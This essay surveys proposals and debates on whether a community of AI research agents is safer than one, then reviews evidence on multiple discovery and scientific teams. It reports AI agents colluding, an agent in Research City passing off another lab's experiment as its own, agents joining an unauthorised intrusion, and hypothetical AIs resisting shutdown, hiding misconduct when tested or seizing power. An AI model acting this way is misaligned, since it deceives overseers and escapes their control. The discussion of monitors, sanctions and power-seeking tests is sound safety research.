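Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a more deliberate division of labour in his 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model, which describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each do a limited job. To develop a vaccine, one service might survey the literature, another propose designs and another look for faults. People would choose one of the resulting plans and carry it out in stages, so that they could still change course. Each service has specified inputs and a limited set of permitted actions, and by default it starts every task afresh. Such a service gains little from instrumental goals, which are aims that help with almost any purpose, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

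Drexler has since applied the idea to language models, and he accepts that one general model might fill every role, with different instructions for each. Safety then depends on how the work is arranged, and the services may still share mistakes. The arrangement is meant mainly to guard against AI systems with goals of their own. It offers less protection against the person who chooses among the plans, who may be the minister.

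The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI systems which act for themselves would win customers over bounded services, because they would be more useful. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is still an economic reason to expect specialists. The best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper ones and software that sends each job to a suitable agent. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task people routinely do) may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which has that ability alone. In their example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the report.

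They present this as a danger. A patchwork could become generally capable without anyone noticing, perhaps suddenly, when someone introduces better software for assigning tasks. The agents might collude, and it would be hard to say who was responsible for what they did. Tomašev and colleagues also say that AI collectives have an advantage because the agents may be copies of one model, which reduces conflict within the group. This probably helps the group get things done, but it also leaves fewer members who might refuse.

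In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately limit each agent. An office assistant, for instance, should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted web pages and freedom to send messages outside, because a malicious page could then instruct it to leak the data. More generally, they would separate planning from execution and the power to propose from the power to approve. Because a coordinating agent with access to everything would bring back the single system they want to avoid, they would also limit coordinators, use several of them and refer critical decisions to people.

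Hyland and colleagues concede that open-ended scientific research may be hard to divide up like this, and would allow more general agents where a task needs them. This matters a lot here because transformative research is likely to be open-ended.

### Institutions for research agents

Several designs from 2026 borrow their checks from courts, regulators and science itself. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) describe a research group in which one agent proposes models, another criticises them, a third tests them against data and a controller coordinates the rest. Evans and colleagues want to separate powers on a larger scale by giving AI systems roles like those in a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge and attorney are well defined whoever fills them. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm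 for bias, and private systems would check public ones in turn.

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, concentrates on review. He would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. He would also record each judgement before the reviewer sees the others, and allow independent appeals. He would hold operators accountable for what their agents do, because an operator can copy or replace an agent at will.

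*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on sanctions. It proposes a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what monitors can observe and which actions are penalized. The aim is to make compliance the best choice even for an agent whose goals have drifted from its developer's intentions. This requires monitors that catch violations and agents that respond to penalties. A fine ought to affect a system that accumulates resources over time, but its effect on a copy that exists for one afternoon's task is less clear.

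Most of this is still only proposed. Evans and colleagues only sketch their audits, and Hyland and colleagues offer a position for debate. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence (market rules, safeguards on individual agents, monitoring and regulation) for a network that does not yet exist at the scale they have in mind. Törnberg calls for experiments to test his own principles. He has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that applies several of them, but he reports no results from it. Jimenez and colleagues do have a working system, Denario. In one trial of its research ability, it identified the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity well behaved.

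Sanctions have been tested more directly in a companion study to *Institutional AI*, in which AI agents acted as firms in a simulated market and could raise prices by jointly producing less. According to the summary in *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026), enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50 to 5.6 per cent of runs, while written instructions not to collude brought no reliable improvement. A simplified market is very different from a laboratory, but the gap between the effects of enforcing a rule and merely stating it is large enough to take seriously.

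Asaria and colleagues have also built the most ambitious of these institutions. Their Research City has had some ten thousand AI researchers in all, with a few hundred lead investigators who compete for computing time. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget, and lead investigators submit a proposal or explain why they declined. Three AI judges separately score each proposal on method, value and boldness, and the winners receive grants. Sceptics can win grants to replicate or refute earlier work, and they exchange no messages with the agents they are checking. Labs present their results at occasional conferences, which gives them time to try different approaches before everyone learns which is ahead, much as Zollman's model would suggest.

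The mayor asked the city to improve the early training of language models. One lab rebuilt another lab's experiment, counted all the computation it used, and reported a method that reached the same quality with about 30 per cent less computation. Other labs that tested the claim did not all agree, and the mayor has called for proposals to settle the question. This is an encouraging example of agents checking one another. But the papers have had no outside review, and Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the city with a simpler arrangement given the same computing power. In one project, an agent found another lab's experiment on the shared computers and reported it as its own earlier work. The city's rules had not prevented this.

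### A productive community without much safety

A community of AI researchers could outperform a single model and be no safer. Nielsen's point about dual use also applies to a wider search, and Singer and Garzino Demo's case is about how much a group discovers. They count it as an advantage that AI teams avoid the friction between human researchers who use different methods, but some of that friction also makes a minister's project hard to staff. Having many agents didn't prevent harm in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an intrusion that nobody had authorised.

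The proponents who write about safety mostly accept this and propose to address it through institutions. Törnberg wants experiments to measure separately what a population of agents can accomplish and whether it keeps to human purposes. He would have human authorities, accountable to the people affected, set collective goals and decide which risks are acceptable. Evans and colleagues say that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. Hyland and colleagues claim only that using many bounded agents moves the risks into areas where people have long experience, such as markets and regulation.

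Asaria and colleagues see the supply of computing power, which the agents cannot increase by rewriting text, as the natural point of human control. Limiting it could help against a population of agents that slips out of control. It doesn't restrain the mayor, who also writes the calls for proposals, chooses which labs receive them and can change the judges. If one lead investigator declines a project, another may take it. Research City looks like a scientific community from the inside, but the person at the top needs the consent of far fewer people than the director of the Manhattan Project did. Restoring the protection that comes from needing many people's consent would require the systems to have different owners, each able to stop the others from going ahead, and none of these experiments has tried that.

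## The view that safety depends on a researcher's motives, not on the number of researchers

People who hold the third view think safety depends on what the researcher wants. A population of AI researchers would need far fewer sanctions and inspectors if each of them reliably refused to do terrible things. If an AI would refuse to build the minister's weapon and would not seize a laboratory for itself, a thousand copies of it should be about as safe as one. If it would do those things given the chance, dividing the work among a thousand copies mainly gives it more chances. Optimists and pessimists can both hold this view, because it leaves open whether a trustworthy researcher is easy to build. In two well-known exchanges, both sides argued mostly about what goes on inside the AI and said little about the institutions around it.

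### Whether an AI could be good at science and bad at seizing power

In September 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky thought the first developers of such AI would have, at best, between three months and two years before many others had it too and somebody destroyed the world with it. He thought they would have to use their own AI to prevent this. Ngo suggested using it for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He expected AI to become far better than people at this research before it became far better than them at gaining power.

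Ngo's main reason was that evolution had barely optimised human brains for science. Our ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings, and their groups rewarded people who gained power. Genes also pass on very little knowledge, so each child has to learn about the world afresh, which Ngo thought made people more self-directed. Ngo concluded that an AI scientist at Einstein's level should be considerably easier to build than an AI equally skilled at taking over the world.

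LeCun's version of the argument from human scientists works only if people are a fair sample of possible minds. Ngo's doesn't depend on this, because he thinks people are more interested in power than research requires. He pointed to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which could do some reasoning but showed little sign of pursuing goals.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Ngo's claim, but thought Ngo would overestimate how far an AI could go in science without becoming able to take over the world, because the two abilities share cognitive machinery. Natural selection favored ancestors who could chip flint handaxes and outwit rivals, and humans later used the resulting brains to build nuclear power stations. Even mathematicians set intermediate goals, proving smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones.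 He thought this was possible in principle, but that the first AI trained to drive red cars successfully would probably be able to drive blue ones too.

The human record supports only half of this, since humans learned science with minds shaped by survival and scheming, but nobody has seen a mind shaped by science alone learn to scheme. AlphaFold 2 is some evidence for Ngo's view, because it became very good at predicting protein structures without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not have predicted this, but he doubted that a system of that kind could design the molecular machines he thought developers would need.

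He also thought science would be harder to make safe than theorem-proving. A computer can check a proof line by line, but people usually have to understand and judge a scientific result. Because scientists form hypotheses about the real world, an AI scientist has to model that world, including its laboratory and overseers. It also has to plan experiments. When it designs a trial to decide between two theories of a disease, it searches for actions with particular consequences, and it could use the same skill to pursue other goals.

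Yudkowsky said an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". The research agents of 2026 go beyond this intermediate case because they choose and run their own experiments, although many of those experiments take place entirely on computers.

Ngo hoped that developers could give an AI only a little of the dangerous ability, for example by training it on experiments lasting hours or days so that it would lose track of anything longer. Yudkowsky replied that a limit set in training may not hold when the AI is used. Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, was trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) but could then handle about 4,000.

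Ngo also distinguished an AI that writes plans for hypothetical situations from one that acts on its plans. Yudkowsky thought the first might be somewhat safer, but that someone could remove most of the difference by giving it the real situation as its hypothetical one. Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent even 1 per cent of its time working out how to kill its operators.

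Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the debate, used an analogy to explain why it might be hard to add restraint to a capable planner. A laser that has to hit a distant target through fog and mirrors will succeed only if something keeps refocusing and redirecting it. Likewise, a plan that works in a complicated world must correct for whatever gets in its way. People who try to switch an AI off are also in its way, and developers want the AI to overcome almost every obstacle except that one.

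Yudkowsky did not claim that this was impossible, but he thought it would require an understanding of minds that developers were unlikely to gain in time. He and Ngo mentioned outside controls, such as monitoring every advanced AI project, which Yudkowsky considered politically unrealistic at the level needed. They focused on the AI's cognition partly because Ngo thought he had more to contribute there than on geopolitics.

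### An AI that imitates one good researcher

In late 2022, Soares had a similar disagreement with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky summarized it in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which Soares reviewed. They built their discussion around a thought experiment.

Karnofsky and Soares imagine developers starting with a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3. They assume the model becomes able to replace a leading alignment researcher just by learning to predict text. The developers then use a small amount of further training, perhaps ten rounds, to make the model act exactly as one particular researcher would, even when given questions and ideas that were not in its training.

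Karnofsky chose this example because he thought it was unusually safe. In it, nobody rewards the AI for spectacular results. He and Soares agree that such rewards would push an AI towards instrumental goals, and would probably teach it to avoid misconduct only when its overseers might notice.

They also agree that a fully faithful imitation of the researcher would be safe. She has some instrumental goals of her own, but she would not release a bioweapon to advance her work. Both men want an AI that reliably avoids obviously dangerous or unintended actions, and neither requires it to share human values perfectly. They disagree about whether training would produce such an AI before it produced a dangerous one.

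Soares thinks an AI has to learn to pursue instrumental goals before it can do important new research. Suppose a researcher has worked out what every neuron in a network does, and her original plan doesn't say what to do next. An AI that imitates her only superficially might decode the first neuron again or write pages of useless text. To do what she would do, the AI needs more general habits, such as asking what the work is for, gaining knowledge that might be useful later and removing obstacles. Soares also thinks it is hard to separate asking "what is this project for?" from asking "what do I really want?", and an AI that asks the second question may not reach an answer its developers would like.

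He thinks that an AI would take much longer to learn reliable restraint than to learn to pursue instrumental goals. Human writing is full of people pursuing such goals, but the researcher's good conduct is consistent with many motives. Even if she secretly wanted to conquer the world and turn it into paperclips, she would not murder strangers for their money, because that would be an ineffective way to do it. The AI could be wrong about her deepest motives and still predict her behaviour correctly, so training would not correct the mistake. Errors in restraint might also persist after training. An AI that is bad at gaining resources can notice that it is failing and improve, but it has no similar reason to notice that its restraint is flawed.

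Soares was about 85 per cent confident that this method would produce either a dangerous AI or a useless one. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely.

Karnofsky suspects that a realistic amount of training could teach an AI to avoid terrible actions. More importantly, he thinks an AI could do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and reflecting little on its own goals. He says that if he accepted Soares's account of research, he too would find it much less plausible that an AI would reliably avoid such actions.

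Soares's confidence comes largely from an imaginary game. One player describes a way the AI could go wrong, and the other describes training data that would have prevented it. They continue until one of them has to suggest something far-fetched. Soares expects his side to win but admits that it is hard to agree on whose suggestions are less believable. This seems like weak support for 85 per cent. Karnofsky's support is not much stronger, since he relies on his own sense of how creative work happens and on conversations with machine-learning researchers.

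### Restraint without perfect goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a different case for optimism in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AI strange, inhuman drives. They expect a superintelligence with such drives to create a future containing nothing people value.

Carlsmith accepts that an AI which pursued slightly wrong long-term goals without limit would probably create a future like that. But he thinks developers only need to build an AI that follows instructions and rejects options for seizing power, not one whose long-term goals are good enough to pursue without limit. Even perfect long-term goals would not guarantee this behavior, because a perfectly benevolent AI might decide that it could do more good by taking over.

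The restraint Carlsmith has in mind works as a filter on actions. An honest person rejects a lie because it is a lie. She doesn't try to minimise her total number of lies, so she may refuse to tell one now even if refusing leads her to tell five later. An AI that followed instructions in the same way would let people switch it off, even though it could not follow any instructions afterwards.

Carlsmith thinks this kind of motive can survive small errors. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI may still reject the lies that matter. He compares it to an image classifier that has an odd concept of a cat but can still identify most new photographs correctly. The oddities would probably matter much more if someone used the concept to create the most cat-like image possible.

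The motives therefore don't have to be completely human. But Carlsmith thinks that training on human writing helps, because models learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early on. By contrast, our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not make them want to spread their genes as such.

This is a good answer to the claim that an AI's values must be exactly right, but it only partly answers Soares. In the discussion with Karnofsky, Soares was already asking only for restraint, and he doubted that restraint learned in ordinary situations would last in strange ones. Carlsmith agrees that the step from situations where an AI cannot seize power to ones where it can may be hard to get right.

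Carlsmith also concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and that rules will get in the way of those results. An AI that will not lie may still find a way to take over without lying. An AI that gives the rules too little weight will break them when the stakes are high, and one that gives them too much may be too cautious to be useful. Despite his relative optimism, he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep smarter-than-human AI from seeking power.

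He, too, thinks safety depends on more than motives. In his account, an AI weighs what it would gain from power against its dislike of the methods, the risk of failure and how satisfied it would be with behaving well. Developers can change this balance by limiting what the AI can do. Moderately good motives may be enough if taking over would be difficult and risky, but they may not be if it would be easy.

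### A decent scientist with a whole community's power

No decent scientist has ever had the combined work of three thousand researchers at her command. This is a problem for the optimists because even a perfect imitation of her would be only as safe as she would be with the same power. Karnofsky and Soares both assume that she would be safe. A reviewer of *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* is less sure, and thinks that plenty of people would abuse unlimited power in ways catastrophic for almost everyone else. The reviewer also suspects that the AI would have to be much more capable than human researchers to be useful, in which case its developers would not be aiming for an exact copy.

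Soares partly anticipates the objection. He thinks training will not prepare an AI for having enough insight to conquer the world. He also points out that most people never invent enough to transform the world, and that most societies that do that much new thinking go through large cultural changes. An AI that did a society's worth of research might change its values just as much, and it would have no colleagues to object.

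However, the objection also counts against the pessimists' focus on motives. An AI that did one researcher's share of the work could have all the machinery Yudkowsky describes and still have no realistic way to seize power. The danger would then depend heavily on how many researchers the AI replaces and who controls its equipment.

Soares replies that a plan that people and AI systems keep revising together is still a plan, and will work only if it overcomes obstacles, however the thinking is divided. This seems right for something like the Manhattan Project, but less convincing for science as a whole, which has no overall plan.

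Optimists can reply that good motives might survive the increase in power. If an AI rejects an action because it is a lie, the size of the reward for lying should make no difference. But Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are a bad idea for AI, and would give each rule a limited weight, so a large enough reward could outweigh the rule against lying. The reply is stronger for an AI that has little use for power, because offering it a thousand times as much would add little to the temptation.

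### What would count as evidence

Karnofsky suggested that Soares should move towards his view if an AI built with roughly the methods of the time became the main contributor to a respectable alignment paper that showed real insight into the problem. The AI would also have to remain silly in many ways, show few signs of reflecting on its goals, and do no terrible harm. This would suggest that useful research doesn't require the dangerous habits Soares describes. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AI often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment.

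Soares thought such a test might not give a clear answer, because he thinks much of the alignment work that others admire is hopeless. The papers from Research City would not settle the matter, since they are about training better language models. Even a clear success would show only that an AI can do good research without seeking power at its present scale, not what it would do if it could take over.

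Evidence about motives is also harder to get for AI than for people. In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith points out that people can judge research by examining the result or the process that produced it. They often have good reason to think a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work. They have less reason to assume this about an AI, so they have to rely more on checking its results. Tools that reveal what an AI is thinking might eventually narrow this gap.

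Developers could test an AI's restraint directly by giving it fake opportunities to gain power. Increasing the apparent reward in stages, from a little extra computing time to control of a whole laboratory, would help show whether the AI becomes more willing to misbehave. Refusing equally often at every stage would be some evidence that its restraint does not depend on the stakes, while a steady decline in refusals would be a strong warning that it does.

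Such tests would need to be very large. If an AI behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If 3,000 copies each had one real opportunity to misbehave a day, that rate would mean about nine failures a day. The number of researchers therefore matters even to someone who thinks safety depends on motives. Failures might also cluster if the copies' errors were correlated.

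A more basic difficulty is that an AI planning to seize power would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test. Carlsmith is very worried about this. He suggests making AI more capable only while it has no way to seize power, then testing it extensively before giving it more freedom. Developers would then not rely on tests of a weaker AI to decide whether to trust a more capable one. But at some point they would still have to give it real opportunities to seize power for the first time.

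Carlsmith also argues that people who treat bad behaviour by AI as evidence of danger should treat good behaviour as evidence of safety. When he wrote the essay, he saw no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue strange long-term goals. Existing cases mostly involved an AI trying to finish a task or pursuing goals that people could easily understand, which is mildly reassuring about motives. Anyone using the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents as evidence in this debate would need to know what the agents were trying to achieve and whether they would have gone further if they could.

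## Whether discoveries come from communities or from a few exceptional people

The objection to the argument from human scientists depends on the claim that nobody has ever been able to produce a transformative advance alone. If Isaac Newton or John von Neumann could have done it, their fairly harmless lives would be direct evidence about a mind with transformative ability, and the original argument would look much stronger. Sociologists and economists have argued about related claims for a century, mostly because they wanted to know who deserves credit for discoveries and which scientists governments should fund.

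Calling science a collective effort can mean that individual scientists are replaceable, because someone else would have made the same discovery; that they are insufficient, because no one could have made it without other people's work; or that they are unimportant, because exceptional scientists contribute little more than ordinary ones. The objection requires only that individuals be insufficient. But the most famous evidence is about whether they are replaceable, and if two people each make the same discovery alone, each was replaceable but also sufficient.

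### Discoveries that more than one person made

In a multiple discovery, two or more people or groups independently make the same finding. Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each arrived at natural selection. In 1922, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. An article in The Psychologist uses the light bulb as an example. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented their lamps in 1879, so a sociologist can argue that the idea was "in the air" and that the lamp would have appeared even if neither man had lived.

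The sociologist Robert Merton took this reasoning furthest. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. Two years earlier he had claimed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so a discovery made by only one person is what needs explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes that passage and recounts one of his examples, Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished when he died in 1810. Others later made the same discoveries, including the laws of electricity now named after Coulomb and Ohm.

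Merton believed that geniuses existed. He thought a genius was someone who did the work of many scientists, although others would eventually have done each piece of it. He looked through about 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers and found 32 discoveries that other scientists also made. It took 30 scientists, several of them famous, to match those 32. A single AI researcher would be an extreme case of genius in Merton's sense.

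Multiples can also arise by chance, without any discovery being inevitable. Suppose many researchers each have a small chance of making any particular discovery, and these chances add up to an average of *m* discoverers per discovery. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly *k* discoverers is *e*⁻ᵐ*m*ᵏ/*k*!. If the average is one, about 26 per cent of possible discoveries have more than one discoverer, even though about 37 per cent are never made. The remaining 37 per cent have exactly one discoverer.

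In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared this model with 264 real cases of multiple discovery that Merton had collected with Elinor Barber. In Price's version of the model, a thousand blindfolded men each reach for one of a thousand apples.

| Independent discoverers | Merton and Barber's cases | Expected out of 1,000, with an average of one |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknowable | 368 |
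| One | Not counted | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |
| Five | 6 | 3 |
| Six or more | 11 | 1 |

From 1978 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used this pattern to argue against Merton. If discoveries were close to inevitable, the average number of discoverers per discovery would have to be high. With an average of five, fewer than 1 per cent of discoveries would go unmade, but there would also be about twice as many quadruplets as doublets. In the collected cases, doublets outnumber triplets by more than three to one and quadruplets by more than ten to one. Simonton also argued that many supposed multiples share little more than a name. INSEAD Knowledge reports that social scientists have fiercely debated what counts as the same discovery, since two people can reach the same idea by different routes and describe it in different words.

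Simonton is right that multiples do not show that discoveries are inevitable, but the good fit in the table does not show that discovery works like picking apples. Merton and Barber's cases are only the ones that historians noticed, and Price was free to choose a total of a thousand. The last row also fits badly, with eleven cases where the model predicts fewer than one. Some discoveries probably attract far more people than others, so a single average for all of them is too simple.

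The chance model also implies that most discoverers have a substitute, even though it guarantees no discovery. If one discoverer were removed from history, the average number of other people making the same discovery would still be about one, because she was only one of a great many who might have made it. The probability that at least one other person would make it is therefore 63 per cent.

### How often somebody else would have found it

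A list of famous cases cannot show how often people make the same discovery independently, because nobody made a matching list of discoveries that had only one author. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that start from a whole population of projects. In one of them, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academics in 1966 and found that 63 per cent had lost a race to publish at least once, but only 1.2 per cent had lost one on their current project. If they were on average halfway through those projects, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

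Simultaneous discoveries can be counted more directly in structural biology. Researchers who work out the shape of a protein deposit their model in a shared databank, usually before they publish, so the deposits show when two teams were working on the same protein. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that this happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins. The rate for American patents appears to be far lower. Between 1998 and 2014 the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

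The review uses these rates to estimate roughly what would happen if the first discoverer gave up. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea is 2 or 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which may well be false, since an idea can become easier to find as related knowledge grows.

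Political divisions provide a crude test over longer periods. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation, and each side developed areas that the other neglected. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had struggled with one problem for twenty years and asked everyone in the country who might know how to solve it. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems.

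Important ideas seem more likely to be found by more than one team. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest, and the most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years is about 12 per cent. New Things Under the Sun concludes that the discovery of central ideas is robust to the loss of any one discoverer, but the discovery of minor ones is not. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only after their discovery are an exception, because few people are looking for them.

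When a transformative discovery is an obvious goal, many governments and firms will pursue it, so one scientist who declines to work on it probably delays it only a little. An unexpected discovery may depend much more on one person. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* warns against reading history as if every discovery had been inevitable, and emphasizes luck and the unknown scientist who is free of established habits of thought.

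### Whether an elite produces the work that matters

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset thought that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of men "astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (quoted in translation in The Spectator, 1972). He meant that modern science divides its problems so finely that ordinary people can solve parts of them. Later writers called this the Ortega hypothesis. If it were true, science would depend on a very broad community.

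The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the idea that discoveries depend on the work of many ordinary scientists by looking at which earlier work physicists cited. In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), they reported that later discoveries built on the work of a relatively small number of physicists, and that even minor papers drew disproportionately on eminent scientists. Critics, including Michael and Barbara MacRoberts in 1987, objected that authors leave much of what they use out of their reference lists, so citations are a poor record of influence.

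Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They took about 868,000 papers from 2003 and nearly ten million references in them to work published since 1996, and sorted both the papers and the cited work by how often they were cited. If Ortega was right, the most cited papers should have drawn on moderately cited work as much as other papers did. Under the rival view, which they named after Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, the most cited papers should have drawn more heavily on earlier highly cited work.

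Bornmann and his co-authors found that the results supported Newton's side in all four broad fields they examined. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences. They worried that researchers might cite papers because they were already famous, so they ran a second analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know which would become famous. The pattern hardly changed. They suggested that funders might concentrate scarce money on scientists with high-impact papers, at least in biology and medicine.

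That recommendation goes further than the evidence. A paper on a busy topic tends to cite popular work and to be cited often itself, and this alone could produce some of the pattern. Bornmann and colleagues concede that top papers also cite a notable amount of middling work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without it. They add that Ortega was writing about experimental science, where technicians and other helpers matter but don't appear in reference lists.

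A simpler problem with the claim that an elite would be sufficient is the elite's size. The top 1 per cent of life-science papers from 2003 would be about 2,500 papers, most of them by several authors, so even this small share of science involves a very large number of people. An elite of this size can still be a community, and its members need not be able to do each other's work.

### What happens when a star dies

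A more direct way to measure one scientist's importance is to see what happens without her. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists who were still doing research. It followed 5,267 pairings of one of these scientists with a co-author at an American medical school, and compared the co-authors with similar ones whose eminent collaborators had lived.

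The co-authors' output, adjusted for the standing of the journals, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The quarter whose research topics were closest to the star's lost the most, about 12 per cent. Co-authors who had worked in the same place as the star lost no more than those far away, and the star's connections to the panels that award government grants made no clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues therefore think that the survivors lost a source of ideas more than a source of favours, although they could not rule out some kinds of favour, such as influence over journal editors.

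A second study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examined what happened to everyone else after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and others after an illness. It compared 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently published with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

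Former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the affected subfields. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 9 per cent more, which made up for the collaborators' decline within five years. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by nearly 40 per cent, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed. Most of the new authors came from outside the subfield, and the growth came mainly from papers that did not build on the star's work.

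The stars do not appear to have kept these people out deliberately. Only three of the 452 sat on government grant panels in their last five years, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to challenge a leading figure, since the effect was strongest where the star had been especially accomplished. They caution against extending the result to fields such as particle physics, where a few very large teams do most of the work.

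Together, the two studies strongly suggest that exceptional scientists matter. They influence what their colleagues produce and what outsiders choose not to try. But their subfields continued after they died, often in a new direction, so the stars were far from indispensable. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* connects the findings to Alzheimer's research, where one theory about the protein amyloid beta received nearly all the money and attention for decades, while other promising ideas received too little. The comparison with AI is loose, but a single AI researcher that led every subfield might discourage outsiders in the same way. It also would not die, as the stars in the 2019 study did at an average age of 61.

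### Why scientists work in larger teams

Researchers working alone produce a shrinking share of research. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, examined 19.9 million papers over five decades and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. The change was just as strong in the social sciences, where the share of papers by teams rose from 17.5 to 51.5 per cent, so expensive equipment cannot be the whole explanation. Teams' papers also attracted more citations than solo papers. Solo authors had once been more likely to write the exceptionally influential papers, but by the end of the period teams were.

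In 2009, Benjamin Jones argued that a growing "burden of knowledge" leads researchers to work in teams. Each generation has to learn more before it reaches the frontier. Newcomers can study for longer or learn a narrower area, and those who learn a narrower area need collaborators for the rest. Jones found signs of this among American inventors, who over time had become older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in teams.

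If Jones is right, a human scientist working alone is insufficient partly because one lifetime is too short to read enough. An AI trained on most of the published literature does not face this limit in the same way, which weakens one reason research has needed a community. Other reasons remain, such as the need for instruments, patients and physical labor.

Large teams may nevertheless be worse at producing new directions. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, who later co-wrote the essay on agentic AI, published an influential study of this in *Nature* in 2019. Their measure of disruption assumes that when a paper changes its field, later authors cite it and stop citing the work it drew on. Suppose six later papers cite only a study, two cite both the study and its sources, and two cite only the sources. The study's score is six minus the two that cite both, divided by the total of ten,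 or 0.4. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means that later authors mostly treat the study as an addition to older work.

Wu and his co-authors studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects and found that work by small teams was more disruptive, meaning that later work more often cited it without also citing its sources. Papers by one author tended to rank far above papers by fifty. Small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas, while large teams developed recent successes. The obvious interpretation is that a few people start new lines of work and communities develop them.

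In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used the measure to argue that papers and patents had become less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that many older papers have no recorded references in the databases. These papers automatically score 1, because no later paper can be counted as citing their references, and this makes the past look more disruptive than it was. Park and his co-authors answered in 2025 that the decline remains when they allow for this.

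Another criticism directly concerns team size. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argued in 2024 that reference lists have grown longer, making later authors more likely to cite both a paper and its sources. In their reanalysis, the disadvantage of larger teams was very small, and above about eight authors it became an advantage. The claim that small teams disrupt and large teams develop is therefore much less secure than it looked in 2019.

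Even if the original finding holds up, it concerns average scores and does not show that small teams are self-sufficient. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) describe progress as mostly incremental, with an occasional breakthrough that moves the frontier. People usually have to do incremental work before a breakthrough, and much more of it before anyone can use the result.

### Results that nobody can produce or check alone

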